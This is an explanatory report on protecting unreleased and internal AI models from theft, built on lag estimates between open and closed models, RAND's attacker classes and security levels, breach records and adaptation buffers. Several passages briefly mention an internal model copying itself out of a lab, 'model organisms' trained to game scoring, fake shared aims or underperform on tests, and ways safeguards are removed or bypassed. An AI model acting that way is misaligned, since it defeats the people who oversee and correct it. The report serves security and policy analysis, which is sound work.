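# Protecting unreleased and internally used AI models when open models are only months behind

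## What counts as an unreleased or internal model, and who might steal it?

AI laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell access to some of their models and keep others private. The private ones include products still being tested and systems that only staff use, some of them for AI research. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download, and these trail the best public products by a few months. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), researchers think China's embrace of such models is closing its gap in AI ability with the United States.

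The case for heavy security is less obvious when open models are only months behind. Protection against a determined thief costs money and slows research. If anyone can download an equal model within months, that protection only prevents the thief from using the model early. Preventing even a few months of early use may still matter a great deal, depending on what the thief could do in that time, which varies with the model and the thief.

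### What the file gives its holder

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The file that stores them takes up terabytes for the largest models, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Laboratories also save copies, called checkpoints, during training, so a working version exists well before the finished one.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that the weights file is such an attractive target because a thief avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief also needs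 the architecture, the structure of calculations that uses the weights, but the weights themselves may reveal it.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and has customers send requests to its servers, where it can screen those requests, keep logs, suspend accounts or retire the model. These controls don't work on a copy held on someone else's machines, and the developer can't recall that copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that safeguards often reside in the weights themselves, so some are copied along with the file. One example is a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the file can remove that tendency with further training.

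An open-weight model gives everyone these powers on the day it is published. RAND leaves such models out of its analysis because guarding particular copies of a public model has no value. Roughly the same reasoning applies to a closed model once an open-weight model equals it. A tie on a benchmark doesn't establish that, since the two models can still differ in the one skill a thief wants.

### The models inside a laboratory

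An unreleased model is one that the public cannot yet use. Internal deployment is a wider category. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* applies it both to unreleased models and to in-house versions of public models that have greater abilities, more access to company systems or weaker safety filters. Several different things fall under that description:

- Future releases under test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was one in March 2026, when a misconfigured content-management system made information about it public earlier than the company intended.
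- Models built only for internal work. A laboratory might train one to help with AI research, or to watch other models for signs of dangerous behaviour, and never plan to sell it.
- Versions without safeguards, which laboratories call helpful-only models. Staff use them in safety research and in evaluations, where refusals would hide what the underlying model is able to do.
- More permissive versions for vetted users. OpenAI announced GPT-5.4 Cyber in April 2026, with extra training in cybersecurity and fewer restrictions. GPT-5.5 Cyber followed three weeks later; OpenAI trained that one mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant gain in skill. Approved defenders get both through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The essay also places here the models that a laboratory trains on, say, biological data to learn how dangerous a model could become after release.
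- Models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, known in the field as model organisms. Some exploit flaws in how their work is scored, some pretend to share their developers' aims, and some underperform on purpose in tests.

A thief would want these models for different reasons. A future release has abilities that nobody outside the developer can buy. A helpful-only version of a public model has abilities that anyone can rent, but without the refusals and monitoring. A model built for AI research would interest a rival developer far more than a criminal. Model organisms are probably the least useful to a thief, since anyone with some skill could train an open-weight model to behave badly.

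Outsiders cannot easily tell how many such models exist. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report groups the company's internal models by name, so a modified Claude Opus 4.6 apparently counts as Claude Opus 4.6 even if Anthropic never plans to release it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that laboratories may never test some derivatives for dangerous abilities because they don't plan to release them. A laboratory that skips these tests may not know which of its models most need protection.

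### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of AI security uses a scale from RAND, which sorts attacks into operational capacity (OC) classes by the resources behind them and pairs each class with a security level (SL). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and extends them from weights to research methods.

| Attack class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
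|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 likely stops these |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers, groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 likely stops most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 likely stops these |
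| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 likely stops most |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most |

States can do more than these budgets suggest, because an agency that already has hacking tools, intercepted communication lines and legal cover pays only the added cost of each operation. Insiders are in the middle class of attackers despite having little money, because they start with access that outsiders have to gain, and because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate.

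A laboratory whose security "likely stops most" attacks could still be breached if it is attacked repeatedly. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets. If a laboratory faced twenty independent attempts in a year and had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping all twenty would be about 36 per cent.

RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to get at model weights, ranging from exploiting software flaws with known fixes to bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. The experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5, so the scale is least certain at the top, where the attackers are states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading laboratories at roughly SL3, below those levels.

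A commercial model has to be online for its customers, which limits how far its developer can isolate it. An unreleased model has no customers, so in principle it could be isolated much more strictly. In practice, researchers want to modify it and engineers want it connected to their code, so it may well be more exposed to insiders. A model used inside a laboratory might also try to copy itself out. RAND's classes describe human operations and do not cover this case, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats it as another insider threat.

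### Two reasons to guard a model, and one clock

The first reason for security is to prevent misuse. Someone who has the weights can use the model for cyberattacks or weapons development, and the developer can't monitor that use or stop it by suspending an account. If misuse is the concern, the thief's nationality hardly matters. A criminal group with a modest number of chips is a problem, and so is anyone it gives the weights to.

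Security also denies rivals a head start. *AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary with stolen weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage and intensify the race between countries. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* applies this argument to internal models. It says China could use a stolen research model to build its own next generation of models. China could also get around American limits on chip exports through distillation, which here means training smaller, cheaper models on the stolen model's outputs to give them its abilities. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't estimate how much time a rival would gain. Its argument also applies only to a thief with the chips and researchers to use the model in these ways.

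Both reasons depend on what can be called the exclusive period: the time until the would-be thief could get an equal model without stealing it, either from an open release or by its own work. For a theft on the first day of internal use, the period can be written as

E = min(D + L, R)

where D is the release delay (from first internal use to public release), L is the public lag (from that release to the first open-weight model that matches it) and R is the time the thief would need to build an equal model. The formula assumes that the laboratory does release the model and that it is the first public model at its level. If the laboratory never releases it, the date on which some open-weight model catches up takes the place of D + L.

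In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model after three months of internal use, and open models match it four months after release. A rival laboratory is five months from building an equal model when internal use begins. If the model were stolen on the first day of internal use, a criminal group that cannot train large models would get its capabilities seven months early, and the rival would get them five months early. If it were stolen on the day of public release, the group would gain four months and the rival two. Thieves therefore gain most by stealing a model at the start of its internal use, when outsiders are least likely to know that it exists.

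Once open models catch up, the theft no longer matters for misuse, apart from harm already done, because anyone can download an equivalent model. It can still matter for competition, because a rival keeps the research it did with the stolen model and can build on it.

### What is publicly known about weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case seems to have come to light since then at the laboratories that train the most capable models, but the finding now needs a qualification outside those laboratories.

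In October 2026 criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and adapts models for other businesses. On October 6 they used stolen internal credentials to reach some customers' secret keys. On October 23 and 24 they got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese account of the company's updated notice, lists unfinished model weights from a few customers among the data the intruders reached. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also names model weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". Neither 杨 nor Greig identifies the models. The attackers seem to have wanted access tokens, which they could resell to people who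 want to use AI models for free, and the weights may have been incidental. If 杨 and Seyfferth are right, criminals have now reached unreleased weights, though at a hosting company and not at a frontier laboratory.

RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both developers had already given the model file to selected outsiders, and the leaks came from those copies.

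The known incidents at the leading laboratories have exposed things other than model weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of how its technology worked. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Such cases concern algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training and running models, which can leak in a conversation as well as in a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights work at once, whereas a stolen method helps only someone able to train models with it, but can then improve every later model. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview. From what is public, the group could use the model but did not take its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

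Distillation copies a model's abilities by using its outputs, so it doesn't require a break-in of this kind. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning from American agencies that six Chinese firms had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. Outsiders can distill an unreleased model only if they have found a way to query it.

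The near-empty record is weak evidence that thefts have not happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a laboratory may not notice the theft. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most such intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Criminals usually have to sell or publish what they take, which exposes them sooner, so the record is probably better evidence about criminals than about states.

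## How far behind are open models, and how far ahead are hidden ones?

For a thief who cannot train large models, the exclusive period is the release delay plus the public lag. Several groups estimate the public lag, with results from two to ten months. Nobody tracks release delays in the same way, so the evidence is a few dated cases and some reporting from inside the companies.

### Measuring the public lag

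The usual method takes an open-weight model's score, looks back for the first closed public model that scored at least as high, and counts the days between the two releases. If an open-weight model with score s comes out on day t, and F(u) is the best score any closed public model has reached by day u, then

lag at release = t − (the first day u on which F(u) ≥ s)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap for major releases since May 2024, using an index from the firm Artificial Analysis that puts models of different years on one scale. The best open-weight model on that index in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, published the weights on November 4 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The first closed model to reach 337 was Claude Fable 5.1, which came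 out on September 1, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release.

Open developers took 64 days to reach Fable 5.1's level. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the best ability anyone could download matched a model that was 93 days old. That age grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, so an average taken over many days will be higher than the lags at release.

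A thief would want to know how long today's best model will stay ahead. Neither number measures that, and past lags are only a rough guide to it. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on December 3 with a score of 368. No open-weight model had reached that score, so the length of its lead was not yet known.

The lags at release also vary a good deal. By Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. That figure measures how far behind American open-weight developers are, but it isn't a public lag in the sense used here. A public lag ends when the first open-weight model catches up, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Ergo's score of 323 four weeks before Ergo's release.

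### Why the estimates disagree

*Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, collects its estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier. Two government bodies do similar work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models against American ones.

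| Source and date | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open and closed models on a general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tests | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
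| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as catching up. For each day in the period covered by its May estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated every model's score each time, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the reruns. This rule is generous, because a model that is probably worse still passes if the data can't rule out a tie. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

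A cross-check supports this. The average gap in those months was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is almost seven months of progress. The same calculation for the earlier period, when the average gap was about 7 points, gives six months instead of three, although the best score rose more slowly for part of that period. The stricter figure of about six months seems better for judging whether a stolen model is still worth having, because a thief would want to know when the free one is really as good.

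The choice of test matters at least as much. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. The comparison measures the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold (usually set every five percentage points) and an open model passing the same threshold. It has about 110 such pairs, some based on developers' self-reported scores.

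CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same split within one model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included tests DeepSeek could not have seen, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on competition mathematics problems where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

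CAISI combines such results with a method borrowed from school examinations. The method assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On its scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than ten times as high.

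Two explanations for the split are probably both true to some extent. Developers can train towards public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. Many public tests are also close to their maximum scores, and when every good model scores above 90 per cent, a test can't show much difference in ability. The private-test gap may also be overstated, because evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower scores. CAISI avoided at least the crudest version of this problem by serving V4 Pro itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

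### Different lags for different skills

The lag can differ between skills in a single model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. At hacking, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, so the lag there was only four months.

Within hacking, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind closed models on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models carry out long attacks on simulated corporate networks without help. The attack on one network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that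 network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks a hacking skill.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights in July 2026. UK AISI / CAISI reported that the model reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, the network attack test, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so an attacker willing to retry could get further than the average suggests. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so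 for 20 of the flaws on average.

These results are hard to state in months because the leading closed models had just made an unusually large jump. On an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, Claude Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. AISI's 4-to-7-month figure is based on open models that had only caught up with the closed models of early 2026, and AISI warns that it does not predict how soon open models will repeat that jump. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). His estimate is longer than AISI's or Epoch AI's, and his company has an interest in the answer.

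An open-weight developer can also deliberately widen the gap in one skill. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before it published the weights. A model that is two months behind on a general index could therefore be much further behind in hacking, the skill many thieves would want.

### Is the public lag shrinking?

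Whether the gap is shrinking depends on how it is measured. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. The time roughly halved from one era to the next. It was 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the current agent era, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. The gap on AISI's hacking tests is also narrower than in 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap rose from three months to four, and the gap on the 17 benchmarks has grown since its low around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

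The halving in catch-up time depends on which model marks the start of the current era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests, and open models took six months to pass it. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time still falls, but by less than a third.

Open developers can also catch up with each advance faster without narrowing the average gap. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the leading closed developers released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. If open developers match each advance in half the time but advances come more than twice as often, the average gap stays about the same.

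Each month of lag also means a larger gap in ability than it used to. Before the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year. Since then it has risen by 14 points a year, so it now rises more in four months than it used to in nine. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi estimates that the model is at least four months behind and probably six. He likewise argues that the gap is fewer months than before, but "the months are denser now".

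Four to eight months seems a fair working range for how far open models trail released closed models in general ability in 2026. The lag may be shorter on popular public tests and longer on skills where a closed model has just improved sharply.

### The months before release

All of these estimates measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes public. CAISI compares only publicly released models. Epoch AI can score a model only if it has enough public benchmark results, and it says its estimate may be too low partly because laboratories hold some models back. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap between open models and the best existing models is therefore larger than any figure in the table above, by at least the release delay.

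Only a few models have a public record of when their unreleased period began. The next table lists four, two of which were still unavailable to the public in late November 2026.

| Model | First known internal use or result | General release | First open-weight equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | December 20, 2024 (results published; first internal use unknown) | April 16, 2025 | Apparently Kimi K2.5, January 27, 2026, on Epoch AI's general index |
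| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 (internal use) | June 9, 2026, through Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class | Kimi K3.1 Pro, by November 4, 2026, on the Artificial Analysis index; in hacking, unknown |
| The "research" version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis | First internal use unknown; result public by November 2026 | None by November 24, 2026 | None known |
| An OpenAI model that helped prove hundreds of mathematical results | First internal use unknown; results public by November 2026 | None by November 24, 2026 | None known |

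The row for o3 shows how much the answer depends on what counts as matching a model. OpenAI published o3's results 117 days before releasing it. Kimi K2.5 passed it on Epoch AI's scores 286 days after the release, for a total lag of more than 13 months. But Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had come within 1.5 points by July 2025, and the two scores' error ranges largely overlap. If that counts as a match, the public lag was 100 days and the total lag was about seven months.

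Mythos Preview is the best-documented case, because Anthropic published the date when internal use began. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage its internal systems, then made it available to staff on February 24. On April 7 Anthropic announced that a limited group of partners could use the model to defend important software, but that there would be no general release, largely because of the model's hacking skills. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, describes as the first Mythos-class model for general use. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, told its customers that Fable 5 offered "Mythos-level capabilities" with strong safeguards. A small group got the same model without its safety filters, under the name Claude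 Mythos 5.

The release delay, D, was thus 105 days. Fable 5 scored at least 323 on Raschka's index, and less than the 337 that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached. An open-weight equal therefore existed by November 4 at the latest, which puts the public lag, L, at 148 days or less. For someone who stole the model on the first day of internal use and could not have trained an equal one, the exclusive period would have been about

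E = D + L = 105 + 148 = 253 days

or a little over eight months. An observer who looked only at the public lag would have estimated less than five.

That figure could be too high or too low. Kimi K3 may already score higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests. If Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, as it had planned, the public lag by that measure was 48 days and the exclusive period was 153 days. But 153 days is probably too short, because Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly for the software around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks.

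The period could be much longer than 253 days for a thief interested in hacking. Kimi K3 was well below the best closed models at hacking, and Moonshot reduced the hacking skills of its successor. If no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview in hacking by December 3, the period had already lasted 282 days.

For a rival laboratory such as Moonshot, the relevant limit may be R, the time it needs to build an equal model itself. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.1 Pro by October 23, twelve days before it published the weights, and must have had a working version even earlier. Open-weight developers also have release delays, during which they are ahead of everyone who waits to download their models.

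The starting date could also be earlier. Staff began using an early version widely on February 24, but a thief could have taken a checkpoint before then.

The two mathematical models in the table have no known start or end date, so outsiders cannot calculate their exclusive periods. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they have made public, but the claim comes from unnamed insiders and includes no number. It has some support, since a hidden Claude model settled a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years. However, a mathematical proof is a poor measure of a general lead and provides little evidence of how good the same model would be at hacking or AI research.

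### Are release delays growing?

Long delays between training a model and releasing it are not new. Cloutier and colleagues point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release in March 2023. That is about twice the delay for Mythos Preview, which they estimate at 114 days by assuming that training ended in mid-February. The o3 delay was similar, at 117 days, but it is counted from the model's public announcement rather than the end of training. Because the starting points differ, these figures can't establish whether delays are getting longer or shorter.

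These figures are biased, however, because a delay can be measured only once the model is released. They leave out any model that a laboratory has kept private for a year and still holds, or will never release. If laboratories start to withhold their best models, the measured delays will therefore stay short for a while. What companies and their staff say about their unreleased models is better evidence of a change in 2026.

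Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a full safety report without a general release. By November, the debate had shifted to whether some models should be released at all. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described researchers who had found no technical way to control the most advanced models, and a disagreement over whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

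People who are worried may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the article how common these views are. The companies' replies are perhaps more informative, because neither company disputed the main point. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Within a week, Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

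Businesses, however, have a financial incentive to use cheap open-weight models, which have become good enough for much of the work they pay closed developers to do. One investor told Axios in July that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' requests, leaving 5 per cent to OpenAI or Anthropic. The technology chief of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks AI, the hosting company whose break-ins the previous section described, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's service for developers was handling at the end of March.

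A developer that charges high prices needs a visible lead over open models, and a better model that it hasn't released doesn't provide one. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will choose profit over safety for this reason. The public lag and the release delay are probably linked, because a laboratory has more reason to release its next model early when open models catch up with its products faster.

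The frequent releases of 2026 do not show that this pressure has made companies release each model sooner after building it. A company can release a model every 51 days even if it keeps each one internal for six months, just as a factory can finish a car every minute although each takes a day to build.

Companies can also earn money from a model without releasing it. Mills reports that some people see a solution in keeping the most capable models within the companies and giving outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. The release delay would then be indefinite, and without a public score for the hidden model, outsiders could not easily tell when an open-weight model had caught up with it.

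## What misuse does protection still prevent?

Protecting a model from theft prevents only the harm that someone could do with it but not with the best open-weight model available at the time. That harm shrinks as open models improve, even before one matches the protected model. A European exemption from security duties follows roughly the same principle.

A stolen model can be more dangerous than an open one because it is more capable or because it lacks safeguards. Open models already lack effective safeguards, and the case against heavy security starts from this fact.

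### The case that theft adds little

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on these kinds of tasks.

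So a criminal can already download a fairly capable model that follows their instructions, whereas breaking into a laboratory at RAND's SL3 would probably take a budget of more than $1 million. The open model is also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A sceptic can add that safeguards on closed products can also be bypassed, since the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that get past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

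The sceptic is probably right about safeguards, although other tests of GLM-5.2 gave a more mixed result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked for working attacks on software without stating a bad purpose. Anyone who runs the weights can also remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A helpful-only copy of an older closed model is therefore hardly worth stealing once an open model is equally skilled.

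But a model that never refuses may still fail at the task. The ten tasks came from ExploitBench, the test built on 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser. CAISI scores a model by how much control it gains over the target across all the flaws. GLM-5.2 got 21 per cent of the available points, GPT-5.5 got 41 and Claude Mythos Preview got 57. CAISI ran the closed models without their usual filters, so a thief with the weights would get close to the same scores. A criminal who stole Mythos Preview in June 2026 would therefore have had a much better tool than GLM-5.2.

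The evidence on biology is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models. The test did not measure whether the answers were accurate, so it doesn't show how much they would help someone make a weapon.

The gap in skill can also close quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and said it had scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24 for GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company achieved this solely by training GLM-5.2 further. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 is three points above CAISI's, so the two sets of results seem roughly comparable. If they are, an open developer had nearly matched Mythos Preview at this one skill less than six months after Anthropic's staff began using it. GLM-5.3 was further behind on Epoch AI's wider set of hacking tests, and Claude Mythos 5 had by then reached 78 per cent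 on ExploitBench. By the end of the summer, protecting Mythos Preview prevented much less of this kind of attack than in the spring, but protecting Mythos 5 still prevented a good deal.

### What defenders do with the time

Protecting a model can still help prevent misuse because it gives defenders months to prepare before an equally capable open model appears. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will have a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available.

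Toner proposes the buffer as an alternative to indefinitely keeping dangerous abilities from spreading, which she thinks would fail. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. If some level of ability is enough to help a novice attack a power grid, more and more people will be able to reach it, and a government that wanted to stop them all would have to watch a growing number of people. Nuclear controls have faced less of this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that they still took decades of diplomacy, even though nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

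She does favour limited efforts to delay the spread, and she counts the current practice of keeping the newest models private among them. Protection against theft is a similarly limited effort. It can't keep an ability scarce for long, but it can stop the buffer from ending early. What happens during the buffer matters as much as its length. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls the general aim societal adaptation, meaning reducing the expected harm from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent.

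The main protection against hacking misuse is to give defenders early access. A laboratory gives a new model to vetted security teams, who use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Users then install the fixes before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview to partners in April followed this plan. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Z.ai took a similar approach on a smaller scale, giving selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and planning to hold back the weights for two weeks.

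These programmes can find many flaws. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or of high severity. But a fix protects only those who install it, and many organisations are slow to do so. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says that hospitals, unlike ransomware crews, cannot change tactics in a week. Publishing a fix may even help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. ExploitBench imitates this situation by giving a model the flawed software and the patch, then having it try to build an attack. Two weeks is probably long enough for a few expert teams to start work but too short for most hospitals to finish it.

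In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) puts that window at months. The letter calls it "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some signatories sell the tools they recommend, but AISI doesn't, and it also describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

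Giving partners early access also adds a security risk, because someone could reach the model through any of them. In April, for example, a group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview.

### Theft on the first day of internal use

The dates for Mythos Preview show how an early theft would affect the buffer. The right-hand column below assumes, hypothetically, that someone copied the weights on February 24 without Anthropic noticing.

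| Day | Date in 2026 | What happened | If someone had stolen the model on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | February 24 | Staff began using the model widely | The thief can start looking for flaws |
| 42 | April 7 | Anthropic announced access for selected partners | The thief has had six weeks' head start |
| 105 | June 9 | The public got a model of the same class, with safeguards | The thief has used the model without outside filters for 15 weeks |
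| 253 | November 4 | An open-weight model of at least equal general ability was available | The theft no longer adds general ability |

Without a theft, the partners had 211 days between getting access and the arrival of an open model of equal general ability. With a theft on day 0, they would have started 42 days behind the attacker. (For hacking alone, the last date could be earlier or later, given GLM-5.3's exploit score and the hacking data that Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro.)

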